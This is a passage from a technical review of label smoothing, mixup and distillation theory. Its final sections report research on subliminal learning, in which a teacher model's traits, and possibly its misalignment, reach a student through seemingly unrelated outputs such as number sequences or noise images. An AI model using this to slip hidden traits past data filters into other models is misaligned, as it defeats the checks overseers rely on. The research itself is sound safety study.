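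The damage was larger on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and let each model answer only the 9,088 images (10%) it was most confident about.

| Smoothing strength | ResNet-50 errors on photographs | ResNet-50 errors on sketches | ResNet-50 overall error | Vision transformer overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
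| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

These ResNet-50 runs all used a weight decay of 0.0001, so weight decay at that strength doesn't prevent the problem.

If a model matched its smoothed targets perfectly, the ranking would survive. A true top probability of π would become (1 − ε)π + ε/K, which keeps the same order. Xia and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in examples that the model fits badly. Compared with the hard-label loss, smoothing changes the slope on the largest logit by

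ε × (probability that the prediction is right − 1/K).

Label smoothing pushes the largest logit down when the prediction is probably right and barely affects it when the prediction is probably wrong, so correct predictions lose confidence relative to errors. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, smoothing adds 0.0999 to the loss gradient with respect to the largest logit on a correctly classified training example, and −0.0001 on a misclassified one.

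Although this argument is about training examples and abstention matters on new ones, the logits measured on held-out images fit it. Among predictions with the same top probability, the wrong ones had larger top logits than the right ones when the model was trained with label smoothing, while the two groups had similar top logits with hard labels. The clustering of scores probably also contributes. If training pulls a typical cat and an odd-looking cat towards the same lead, the lead is less useful for predicting which of the two the model is likely to get wrong.

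The proposed fix needs no retraining. It subtracts the mean from the logits, divides them by their p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers, ignoring signs) and uses the largest result as the confidence. Xia and colleagues used held-out images to choose p between 1 and 8. Cattelan and Silva had already shown in 2024 that this method helps some models and not others, though the reason was unclear.

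Suppose two logits dominate, and they are 10 and 8 for one image and 5 and 3 for another. The softmax depends only on the gap between them, which is 2 for both images, so both get a top probability of 0.88. With p = 5, the normalized confidence is 0.945 for the first image and 0.985 for the second. Normalization therefore gives lower confidence to predictions with large top logits, which are more often wrong under label smoothing.

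With this correction, the smoothed models abstained about as well as the hard-label models and kept their slightly lower error at full coverage. The correction made little difference to models trained on hard labels, whose top logits carry no extra information about errors. In one of the street scenes, a large misclassified area still had high confidence after normalization in both the hard-label and the smoothed network.

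## What do label smoothing and mixup do to the features of a deep network?

So far the classifier's inputs have been fixed, and training has changed only the weights on them. In a deep network, only the last layer is a linear classifier. Its inputs are features, which the earlier layers compute from the image, and training changes those too. The network can therefore match a soft label by moving the examples' features as well as the boundary. Theorists have proved much less about where training ends up in this case, and most of their proofs concern simplified models.

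### Neural collapse

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported that deep classifiers settle into a very regular shape when training continues long after the training error reaches zero. They called it neural collapse. Three things happen to the last-layer features of the training examples:

- All the examples of a class gather at one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, end up equally long and as far apart in angle as possible. That means 120 degrees between any two of three classes, and about 96 degrees for ten.
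- The weight vector of each class points along that class's mean.

The tight clusters that Müller and colleagues saw under label smoothing have this shape.

Theorists mostly explain it with the unconstrained features model, which drops every layer below the last and trains each example's features directly, as if they were weights. They justify this on the grounds that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so it could produce any features.

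This simplified model leaves out the images, so it treats a blurry photograph of a cat the same as a clear one and can't predict where the features of a new photograph will lie. It also penalizes the size of the features, whereas real weight decay penalizes the weights that produce them.

In *Are All Losses Created Equal*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) proved that every global minimum of this model is a collapsed solution when there is weight decay, the classes are equally large and there are more feature dimensions than classes. The result holds for hard labels, label smoothing and focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. For a given average lead of the correct logit over the wrong ones, each of these losses is lowest when the wrong logits are all equal. Among the features and weights that produce such logits, the collapsed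 arrangement has the smallest weight decay penalty.

They also proved that every local minimum of the label smoothing loss in this model is a global minimum. At any other point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves downwards in some direction, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely doesn't converge there.

Label smoothing therefore doesn't change the shape of the solution, only its size. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, worked out the size exactly. With K classes and N training examples, the correct logit leads each wrong one by

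log(K/s − K + 1), where s = ε + √(K N λ₁ λ₂).

Here ε is the smoothing strength, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weight decay on the classifier and on the features. Without weight decay and with ε = 0.1, the formula gives the familiar lead of 4.51 for ten classes. Weight decay enters the formula only by adding to ε, so in this model it works like extra smoothing. If weight decay adds 0.01 to ε, hard labels give a lead of 6.90, and smoothing of 0.05 lowers it to 5.06.

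The result depends on features and weights being free to change length. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) studies a model that fixes every feature and weight vector at length 1 and multiplies the logits by a constant τ. In this model, label smoothing still leads to collapse when τ is small, but not when it is large. A collapsed solution has a lead of τK/(K − 1), which for ten classes and ε = 0.1 exceeds the target of 4.51 once τ is above about 4.06. The network can then lower the loss by tilting each feature vector into a direction that the classifier ignores, and different examples of a class can tilt in different directions.

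### Faster and tighter collapse under smoothing

Guo and colleagues trained ResNets for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of small photographs, using either hard labels or label smoothing with ε = 0.05. With smoothing, the features collapsed sooner, the clusters ended up tighter relative to the distance between them, and the class means came closer to the ideal arrangement. Even when both networks had equally tight clusters, the classes were arranged more regularly in the one trained with smoothing. Collapse and test error changed little for ε between 0.02 and 0.8.

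The penalty that label smoothing adds to the hard-label loss depends only on how far the correct logit is above the average logit, not on how the wrong logits differ from each other. For a given gap, uneven wrong logits therefore raise both losses by the same amount. So Guo and colleagues can't be quite right that the regular arrangement comes from a pressure towards equal wrong-class logits that is absent with hard labels.

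Label smoothing and hard labels differ in how far training raises the correct logit above the average wrong logit. Suppose there are ten classes, with four wrong logits one unit above their average, four one unit below and one equal to it. This unevenness adds 0.04 to the loss when the correct logit's lead is 4.51, but only 0.0002 when the lead is 10. Smoothing keeps the lead small enough that unevenness still matters, while hard labels let it grow until unevenness hardly affects the loss.

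Guo and colleagues proved that, in the free-features model, smoothing makes the loss better conditioned at its minimum. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest nonzero one, and gradient descent usually needs fewer steps when it is low. For the features and the classifier taken separately, it equals the number of classes times the probability of the correct class. With ten classes, that is close to 10 for hard labels and about 9.5 for smoothing of 0.05. This five percent difference is too small to explain why the features collapse faster with smoothing.

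The absolute curvature changes much more. The flattest directions are the ones that even out the wrong logits, and the curvature there is proportional to the product of the lead and the probability of a wrong class. In the example with leads of 6.90 and 5.06, this curvature is about four times larger with smoothing. At the same learning rate, a network should then even out its wrong logits about four times faster with smoothing near the minimum. This calculation uses the simplified model, but it fits the measurements better than the condition number does.

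Tighter clusters have a drawback on new images. The table gives the expected calibration error in percent, before and after rescaling the logits with a temperature.

| Dataset | Hard labels | Smoothing | Hard labels, rescaled | Smoothing, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.13 | 3.78 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.89 | 6.73 | 5.56 | 6.52 |
| STL-10 | 10.51 | 12.51 | 1.30 | 2.12 |

After rescaling, the smoothed network is worse on all three. Guo and colleagues suggest that strong collapse pulls misclassified test images close to the mean of the wrong class, which makes the network confident about them. In a CIFAR-10 run, the loss on misclassified test images rose after epoch 350 while those images kept moving toward the wrong class mean. This agrees with Xia and colleagues' finding about abstaining.

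The evidence is mixed on whether the extra collapse improves accuracy. Guo and colleagues found lower test error with smoothing on all three datasets. Zhou and colleagues, who trained Wide ResNets of four widths, found nearly identical test accuracy for hard labels, smoothing, focal loss and squared error once the network was wide enough and trained for 800 epochs. They conclude that one loss beats another only when training stops short of collapse. Among other differences between the experiments, Guo and colleagues used no data augmentation, which leaves more room for any regularizer to help. Neither result follows from the theory, which covers only training data.

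### Where mixup puts the blends

Mixup trains a network on blends of examples, so the features can't all gather at the class means. *Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) examines these features in a Wide ResNet and a vision transformer on three image datasets. Blends of two examples from the same class land at the corner for that class, as in ordinary collapse. Blends of different classes form narrow channels along the decision boundary between those classes, and their features crowd together as the mixing weight λ approaches ½.

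When Fisher and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the features of blended examples formed straight lines from corner to corner. Cross-entropy gives a different pattern because of its ideal logits. A blend with λ = 0.9 should have a gap of only log 9, or about 2.2, between the logits of its two classes. With α = 1, four fifths of all blends have a λ between 0.1 and 0.9, so their ideal gap is at most 2.2, whereas the ideal gap for an unmixed example is far larger. Most blends therefore belong close to the boundary, and only nearly pure ones belong near a corner.

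Fisher and colleagues also computed the best features in the free-features model, assuming that the class weight vectors have the collapsed arrangement. They measured this arrangement in their networks but did not prove that mixup produces it. Under this assumption, the best feature for a same-class blend is the corner for every λ, and for any other blend it is a combination of the weight vectors of the two classes. In their worked example, with ten classes and very light weight decay, the lead is about 15.7 at a corner and 2.2 for a blend of two classes at λ = 0.9.

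The computed channels form a hexagon when projected onto a plane, but in several real networks they were longer and bulged outwards. Stretching the computed features in the same way raised the loss only slightly, so the loss does not tightly constrain their shape. When Fisher and colleagues fixed the classifier in the collapsed arrangement from the start, the channels looked more like the hexagon, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same (97.35%, against 97.30% with a trained classifier).

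The channels offer a plausible but untested explanation for why mixup improves calibration. If a test image resembles a noisy blend, its features fall near the boundary, where the network is less confident and more often wrong.

### Does gradient descent reach collapse?

The theorem that gradient descent finds the collapsed solution relies on weight decay. Without it, the hard-label loss has its minimum at infinity, and many arrangements of features drive the loss to zero. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, still converges to the collapsed directions in the free-features model.

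The proof assumes that the number of classes, K, is a power of two and that training starts from a point built from a matrix of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. From there, the softmax preserves the structure of the logits, and only K − 1 numbers change during training. With eight or more classes, training from some starting points first moves away from collapse by the usual measures, and as the logits grow, it can stay near a wrong arrangement for an arbitrarily long time.

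This result is for hard labels, and nobody seems to have published a counterpart for soft ones. The endpoint, at least, is easier with label smoothing. Write W for the matrix of class weight vectors and H for the matrix of features, so that the logits are Z = WH. Two facts are enough:

- The smoothed loss has only one best set of centred logits, with a lead of g for the correct class and equal wrong logits.
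- Gradient flow never changes the difference WᵀW − HHᵀ. If training starts close to zero, the two matrices stay practically equal.

Together they give (WWᵀ)² = ZZᵀ and (HᵀH)² = ZᵀZ. The logits therefore determine every length and angle among the weight vectors and among the features, and the logits that minimize the label-smoothing loss give the lengths and angles of neural collapse. So if training from a tiny initialization reaches the minimum, the weights and features collapse even without weight decay. The initialization matters because the loss alone determines only the logits. Otherwise, two images of cats could keep different features in directions that the classifier ignores.

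For hard labels, *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) still treats the features as free variables but puts several weight matrices between them and the logits. With two such matrices and at least six classes, or three matrices and at least four classes, collapse remains a local optimum but no longer has the largest margin. Solutions with larger margins use fewer dimensions to represent the classes.

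This is because a product of matrices can produce larger outputs when each matrix concentrates its norm in a few directions. For the same weight norm, a solution that uses r dimensions reaches logits ((K − 1)/r)^(L/2) times as large as those of the collapsed solution, where L is the number of weight matrices. With ten classes, five dimensions and four matrices, the logits are 3.2 times as large. Larger logits lower the hard-label loss, even though the angles between classes are smaller. In the limit of many layers, the best solution within a restricted family spaces the classes evenly around a circle.

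Label smoothing takes away this advantage, because the loss rises once the correct class's logit leads the others by more than the ideal amount. The ideal smoothed logits span K − 1 dimensions, so a solution that uses fewer cannot reach the minimum at any depth. This result covers only the endpoint of training without weight decay. Earlier work on the same model showed that weight decay makes collapse suboptimal in deep models too. Training could also spend a long time near a low-dimensional arrangement before leaving it. For hard labels, Garrod and colleagues proved that depth favours such arrangements early in training, while large width and a random start work against them. Nobody has worked out how these effects balance for soft labels.

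### Features that ordinary training skips

In the free-features model, no image feature is easier to learn than another, so the model can't explain which ones a network learns. A second line of theory uses simplified images to work out which features a small network learns.

Chidambaram and colleagues did this for midpoint mixup, starting from the two-feature data they used for their linear result. Each class has two features, which they call views, such as the face and the tail of a cat. Each example contains the first view with strength β and the second with strength 1 − β, where β varies between 0.1 and 0.9. Either view alone is enough to classify every example.

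Suppose a network has come to rely on the first view. With hard labels, every cat gets a high score, because every cat contains at least a tenth of that view. The errors therefore shrink toward zero, and the gradient that would teach the second view shrinks at least as fast as exp(−0.1 × lead), where the lead is how much more weight the first view has. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that midpoint mixup keeps the gradient on the second view above a fixed size, of order 1/K² for K classes. If a cat with a strong first view is blended with a ship whose first view is weak, the network assigns too much probability to "cat", and only weight on the second view can correct that.

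A linear model trained on this data learns both views anyway. The main theorems instead cover a two-layer convolutional network and a noisier version of the data. In that setting, ordinary training learns only one view for almost all classes, while midpoint mixup learns both views for every class, each with high probability. On image benchmarks with extra features added, midpoint mixup beat ordinary training and did about as well as standard mixup.

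Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, studied data in which each example has only one view, either a common one (say, brown cows) or a rare one (black cows), along with a lot of random noise. With n training examples, the rare view appears with probability about n^(−3/4), so about ten out of 10,000 examples have it.

They proved that a two-layer network trained on hard labels fits the few black cows in its training set by memorizing their noise, and then fails on new black cows. Mixup blends black cows with brown ones, which couples the gradients of the two views. Because the network learns the common view quickly, this coupling helps it learn the rare view before it memorizes the noise, and its test error comes close to zero. The two methods' test errors differ by about the share of rare examples, which is one in a thousand here.

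Zou and colleagues mixed the inputs and the labels in different proportions, for example 0.7 for the image and 0.8 for the label. On CIFAR-10, the gain over ordinary training was similar to or larger than that of standard mixup. Mixup's benefit therefore can't depend on the network interpolating exactly linearly. Carratino and colleagues' correlated-noise explanation is consistent with this result, since the label still moves towards the partner image's class whenever the image does.

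In the second, they switched mixup off partway through, and the test error was about the same as with mixup throughout, or lower. This fits their proof, in which the rare view catches up early. It also suggests that a theory of where mixup training converges may not explain mixup's benefit, because this run finished with hard-label training.

### When mixup adds a feature and when it drops one

Chidambaram and Ge's result, in which mixup ignored the varying object and relied on a constant background, seems to contradict these proofs only because the data models differ. In each case, mixup learns the weights that give all the examples of a class nearly the same score.

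| Data | Strength of the features within one class | Weights that give equal scores | Features mixup uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two views in every example | β and 1 − β | Equal weight on both views | Both |
| A common or a rare view | One of the two, always at full strength | Equal weight on both views | Both |
| Object and background | Object from 1 to 10, background always 0.1 | Background only | Background only |

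With two mirrored views, a weight of w on each gives a score of βw + (1 − β)w = w for any β. Putting weight on only one view would make the scores vary by up to a factor of nine. In the data with common and rare views, a network that puts no weight on the rare view gives black cows a score near zero and brown cows a high one. Weight on the varying object increases the spread of the scores.

The two views' strengths don't need to mirror each other. If they varied independently, their sum would still vary less, relative to its average, than either one alone. So "mixup learns diverse features" and "mixup ignores high-variance features" are each true for the data they were made about, and the useful question about a dataset is whether an extra feature makes the scores steadier. This comparison covers only where the loss is low, so it doesn't replace the proofs about training dynamics, and no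 single theorem covers all three kinds of data.

### Two moons

A small experiment on the two-moons dataset shows the effect on a decision boundary. The dataset has two classes, each a noisy half-circle of points in the plane, and the half-circles interlock. Pezeshki and colleagues had noticed in 2020 that when the half-circles are far enough apart, a neural network separates them with a nearly straight line that doesn't follow their curves.

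Chidambaram and colleagues repeated this experiment in their paper on when mixup works, using the same data and a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. They averaged the boundaries over ten runs of 1,500 epochs. The ordinary network again classified points almost entirely by their horizontal position. With mixup, at both α = 1 and α = 1,024, the boundary curved strongly to follow the half-circles.

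They also prove a theorem that suggests the same. The best mixup classifier assigns a new point to class A if the point lies on lines between training examples of A and other classes, is always nearer to the A end, and never lies on a line between two examples of other classes. Such points can be up to half the distance from A to the nearest other class, so the boundary can stay away from both classes along their whole length. The theorem concerns the best classifier among nearly all functions, not the one that gradient descent finds, and for the experiment they report pictures of boundaries rather than error rates. Oh and Yun's sine-curve experiment showed the same tendency, though less strongly.

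### Random labels and flat minima

When the loss has a finite minimum, a network with more weights than examples usually has a surface of minima. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, might have a score of u × v for its single training example. With two classes and smoothing of 0.1, the ideal score is 2.94, so every pair with uv = 2.94 minimizes the loss, including (1.72, 1.72) and (5.89, 0.5).

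Noise in the gradient can move the weights along such a surface. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), Damian, Ma and Lee proved that random label noise moves them towards minima where the loss curves less. For two-class problems, they smooth the labels by randomly flipping each one with a small probability p every time training uses it. The smoothing gives the loss the finite minimum that the theorem requires, and the random flips keep the gradient noisy even at that minimum.

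Flipping labels at random adds gradient noise that is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. If each label is flipped with probability p = 0.05, which corresponds to smoothing of 0.1, the predicted probability of the correct class at the minimum is 0.95. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is then −0.05 when the label is right and +0.95 when it has been flipped. These slopes average to zero, but their variance is p(1 − p) = 0.0475, which equals the curvature of the loss in the score.

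As a result, the weights jitter by about the same amount in every curved direction, with a variance of η/(2B) for a small step size η and batch size B. Jitter costs more where the loss is more curved. On average, training therefore behaves as if the loss had an extra term,

(η/4B) × (sum of the curvatures in all directions).

On the surface of minima, this sum is proportional to the average squared length of the gradient of the scores with respect to the weights. For the two-weight network that is u² + v², which is 5.9 at (1.72, 1.72) and 34.9 at (5.89, 0.5), so the weights drift towards the balanced pair. With a step size of 0.1 and a batch of 128, the factor η/4B is about 0.0002, so the drift takes much longer than fitting the labels. In a linear model, the gradient of a score is the input, so every minimum is equally flat, the weights do not drift, and the endpoints derived for linear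 models do not change.

Label smoothing as normally implemented doesn't produce this drift. With a fixed smoothed target, once every example has its ideal score, every example's gradient is zero, and so is every batch's. Szegedy and colleagues' random relabelling and the averaged target they derived from it therefore have the same minima, but long training runs tend towards different ones. A fixed teacher's probabilities also add no label noise. Mixup draws new pairs and a new λ at every step, so its gradient stays noisy unless the network fits every possible blend. The flip calculation doesn't show which way that noise pushes the network.

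## What does gradient descent add when a network is distilled?

A linear student trained on a linear teacher's probabilities ends with the teacher's weights, or with their projection onto the span of the training inputs if there are too few examples. Deep students copy their teachers less faithfully. Stanton and colleagues found that students often fail to match the probabilities they train on, and that a student that matches its teacher closely can do worse on new data than one that doesn't. This happens even in self-distillation, where student and teacher have the same architecture, so an exact copy is possible.

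Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, examined these mismatches example by example, comparing the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to the teacher's top-ranked class in more than 20 combinations of networks and datasets. The student usually exaggerated the teacher's confidence, whether low or high. In every image setting, the student was less confident than the teacher on many training or test images where the teacher's confidence was low. In most text settings, the student was also more confident than the teacher on examples where the teacher was already confident.

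### Large directions first

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the pattern to the order in which gradient descent learns. In linear regression with squared error, that order has an exact formula. Split the inputs into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue λ, which here is the sum of the squared inputs along that direction. If the weights start at zero and the steps are very small, the weight along a direction reaches a share

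1 − exp(−λt)

of its final value after training time t (the number of steps times the step size). Directions with large eigenvalues therefore fill in first.

Now stop this model at time T and use its predictions as the labels for a student. The student goes through the same process on labels that already have the teacher's shares built in. After its own training time t, its share is

(1 − exp(−λt)) × (1 − exp(−λT)).

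Suppose there are two training inputs, A = (0.95, 0.10) and B = (0.32, −0.30), both with the label 1. The first coordinate has an eigenvalue of about 1 and the second of about 0.1. Weights of about (1.26, −2) fit both labels exactly. The teacher stops training at time 3.

| Model | Share of the first weight | Share of the second weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, time 3 | 95% | 26% | 1.09 | 0.54 |
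| Student, time 3 | 90% | 7% | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| Student, time 6 | 95% | 12% | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| Student, trained forever | 95% | 26% | 1.09 | 0.54 |

At time 6, the student has caught up with the teacher on the first weight but has less than half of the teacher's second weight. Compared with the teacher, it gives A, which already had the higher score, an even higher score and gives B a lower one. If it trained forever, it would converge to the minimum of the distillation loss, where it copies the teacher, so the exaggeration comes from stopping after a finite time.

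Nagarajan and colleagues proved the general result that when the student and teacher have each learned a large direction equally well, the student always has less of any smaller direction. In the example, the teacher had 21% of the second weight when it passed 90% of the first, at time 2.33. The student has only 7% of the second weight when it reaches 90% of the first. When λt is small, the teacher's share of a weight is roughly proportional to λ and the student's to λ², so a direction with a tenth of the eigenvalue gets a tenth of the weight in the teacher and a hundredth in the student.

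### What happens in real networks

The theorem covers only linear models and squared error. To test the idea beyond that setting, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST-based data with cross-entropy and tracked how much of its first-layer weights lay along each direction of the data. They plotted randomly chosen pairs of directions against each other. The teacher moved faster along the larger direction in almost every pair, and the student favored it more strongly. They also tested a convolutional network.

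They then gave some CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels. A wrong label fits no broad pattern in the data, so it lies mostly along the small directions, and a teacher that stops early learns it poorly. The student learned these labels even less well, and a ResNet-56 trained on the outputs of an identical ResNet-56 was about 3% more accurate than its teacher. This fits Menon and colleagues' view that a good teacher removes label noise. The student's weaker fit to the wrong labels also explains how it could beat its teacher, which their view leaves open because a student that only copied the cleaned-up labels could at most match it.

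The same exaggeration can hurt accuracy. On ImageNet, students also exaggerated their teachers' confidence, but distillation made them less accurate. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect the cause is the teacher's errors on its own training set, where a ResNet-18 reaches only 78% accuracy. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with two ResNet-56 teachers, one that had fit every training label and one that had fit only half of the dataset. Students of the first teacher were more accurate than networks trained the ordinary way, while students of the second were less accurate.

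Switching the student to hard labels halfway through training helped with the half-trained teacher and hurt with the fully trained one. This is decent evidence for their explanation, and it gives a practical rule for when to return to hard labels.

### Distilling the same model repeatedly

Nagarajan and colleagues built on an earlier proof by Mobahi and colleagues about self-distillation without gradient descent, in which each model is the best fit under a penalty on its squared size. In linear regression with a penalty of strength c, the best fit keeps a fraction λ/(λ + c) of the unpenalized weight in each direction. A student trained on this model's predictions under the same penalty multiplies the weight by that fraction again.

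With the eigenvalues from the example and c = 0.1, the shares change as follows.

| Model | First weight (eigenvalue 1) | Second weight (eigenvalue 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 91% | 50% |
| After one round of self-distillation | 83% | 25% |
| After two rounds | 75% | 13% |
| After nine rounds | 39% | 0.1% |

One round of self-distillation shrinks the second weight more than a stronger penalty that shrinks the first weight equally. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.21 also brings the first weight down to 83%, but it leaves 32% of the second weight, where self-distillation leaves 25%. If the small direction is mostly noise, a round or two helps. With enough rounds, self-distillation shrinks the useful direction too, until the model fits nothing.

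Mixing the true labels back in stops this collapse. If each student trains on an equal mixture of the true labels and the previous model's predictions, the shares settle at 83% and 33%, the same as in a single fit with c = 0.2. More generally, if the true labels have weight α, repeating the process indefinitely gives the same result as one fit with a penalty of c/α. The extra filtering of small directions is therefore strongest when the student trains only on the previous model's predictions.

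Mobahi and colleagues argued that early stopping and distillation regularize in opposite ways, because early stopping spreads the solution over more directions while distillation concentrates it on fewer. Nagarajan and colleagues replied that this is true only without gradient descent. With gradient descent, the two formulas above have the same form, and distillation strengthens the effect of early stopping.

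If only the teacher uses weight decay, a linear student that starts from zero and trains to convergence still recovers the teacher's weights, including the shrinkage from weight decay. This is because the penalty leaves the teacher's weights in the span of the training inputs.

*Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation*, discussed in the comparison with label smoothing, describes a similar inheritance in an idealized model where the data come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. A student can inherit a larger teacher's regularization, and the teacher's quality limits how well the student generalizes.

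### Does a student need fewer neurons?

This assumes that the student has enough capacity to follow its teacher, but the usual purpose of distillation is to train a smaller network. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) compared how many neurons gradient descent needs with soft labels and with hard labels in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*. They studied a two-class ReLU network with one hidden layer and trained only the hidden weights. After every step, they pulled a neuron's weights back if they had moved too far from their random starting values.

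Their answer depends on a margin γ that measures how well random, untrained neurons separate the classes, not on the margin of the finished network. A ReLU neuron with random weights z passes an input x on if z·x > 0 and blocks it otherwise. Imagine infinitely many such neurons and a linear classifier on what they pass on, with a weight vector v(z) of length at most 1 for each neuron. The score of x is the average of v(z)·x over the neurons that pass it on. With the sign flipped for the negative class, every training example scores at least γ. Some positive γ exists whenever no two training inputs are parallel.

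The teacher is this infinite classifier. Its scores are very small, at most ½ in size, because a random neuron passes an input on only half of the time and no input is longer than 1. It therefore never gives a class a probability above 0.62. To reach a training error of ε, averaged over the run, these numbers of neurons are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms:

- 1/(γ²ε) with the teacher's soft labels;
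- 1/γ⁴ with hard labels.

The hard-label bound depends strongly on γ because the weights have to move far. With γ and ε both at 0.01, each neuron in the proof can move about 1,200 times as far with hard labels as with soft ones, for a network of the same width. A neuron that moves far activates on different inputs, which disrupts the network's initial features, so the proof requires a wider network to keep each neuron's movement small.

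Soft labels have a drawback when the teacher's probabilities are all close to ½, because a student can then put an example on the wrong side of ½ while barely raising its loss. To guarantee an error of ε, the proof must therefore show that the loss falls to about γ²ε, which is where the 1/ε comes from.

Mandal and colleagues conclude that soft labels need fewer neurons when γ is no larger than ε. But their formulas give soft labels the smaller bound whenever γ² is below ε, and hard labels the smaller bound otherwise. The constants are very large. For 1,000 inputs of length 1 and a guarantee that holds with probability 97%, γ = ε = 0.01 gives bounds of about 47 billion neurons with soft labels and 650 billion with hard labels. At γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bounds are 4.7 billion with soft labels and 90 million with hard labels.

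Both bounds give a sufficient number of neurons, but nobody has proved that hard-label training fails with fewer, so comparing them can't establish that soft labels need a smaller network. The experiments are more persuasive. Mandal and colleagues trained tiny networks to tell the digits 5 to 9 from 0 to 4, using a teacher with 512 hidden neurons. In an easier version, they removed the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, which people and networks often confuse.

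| Digits | Hidden neurons in the student | Accuracy with hard labels | Accuracy with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without 1, 4, 7 and 9 | 8 | 97.19% | 97.67% |
| Without 1, 4, 7 and 9 | 4 | 93.04% | 95.83% |
| All | 8 | 95.77% | 96.58% |
| All | 4 | 88.84% | 95.62% |

With four neurons, the hard-label student did 4.2 points worse on the harder task, and the soft-label student did 0.2 points worse. A small VGG image network trained to tell cats from dogs also gained more from its teacher after the researchers added noise to the photographs. Both results fit the theory's prediction that harder problems benefit more. But a four-neuron network is too small to rely on its random starting features, so the proof probably doesn't explain why these students did well.

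### Matching outputs that have nothing to do with the task

Distillation can also pass a trait from teacher to student through outputs unrelated to that trait, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as subliminal learning. They gave a language model a preference for an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything that wasn't a number, and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy came to prefer the same animal.

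Part of the explanation is a short theorem about gradient descent. Let the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that training makes to the teacher's weights. On any input x, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting outputs by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error and step size η, changes its weights by

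η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ.

The inner product of this change with Δ is η times the squared length of J(x)Δ, which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or doesn't move at all if the teacher's outputs on x haven't changed. This is true for any x, including random noise. Soft-label cross-entropy gives the same sign because it is convex in the logits.

If Δ came from a single gradient step on the teacher's own loss, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student never sees the teacher's task. The theorem covers only one step, and it assumes that the student and teacher start from the same parameters and that the steps are small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

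In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over a whole training run, using a digit classifier that Cloud and colleagues introduced. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that don't correspond to any digit. The teacher is trained on MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise. Its training uses no digit images, labels or digit outputs.

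Over 100 runs, these students averaged 55% accuracy on the MNIST test digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of the steps, but the average cosine between it and the classification gradient was below 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed that tiny component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before. So, at least in this network, the alignment causes the learning, through small effects that add up over training.

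A penalty that kept the student's outputs close to their starting values early in training lowered accuracy only to 49%. Kitkana and Arora worry that a student could inherit unwanted behaviour from a misaligned teacher even when the training data look entirely safe, and that methods that only weaken the alignment won't prevent it.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the algebra to many steps by splitting each update into a part that always helps and a remainder that is assumed, without proof, to average out as noise. Its one-hidden-layer digit classifier reached 75% accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.5% with different ones. Updating only the shared hidden layer gave 73%, while updating only the weights of the extra outputs left the student at chance. Noise images worked better than real digits, and shuffled or constant images did worse than either,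 so "any input" in the theorem means only that no input does harm, not that every input helps the student learn.

### When the starting weights differ

A toy network shows how a student can go wrong when it doesn't share the teacher's starting weights. The network has one trainable weight w, a class output w·x and an extra output b·w·x, where b is fixed. The teacher and student both start at w = 1, and training moves the teacher to w = 1.1. If they have the same b, whether 1 or −1, matching the teacher's extra output moves the student to w = 1.1 too. If the teacher has b = −1 and the student has b = 1, the student has to reach w = −1.1 to match, which gives its class output the wrong sign.

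The same toy network also shows that a shared start isn't necessary. A student that starts at w = 0.3 but has the teacher's b still ends at 1.1. Similarly, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) conclude from MNIST experiments in *Learning Through Noise* that the student needs output layers compatible with the teacher's, but not closely matched starting weights. Li and colleagues' failed student doesn't contradict this if its different start also gave it different output layers.

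In language models, the evidence on students that start from different weights than their teacher depends on the kind of label. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions. A student built on the same base model became better at counting letters after training on those answers alone. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training.

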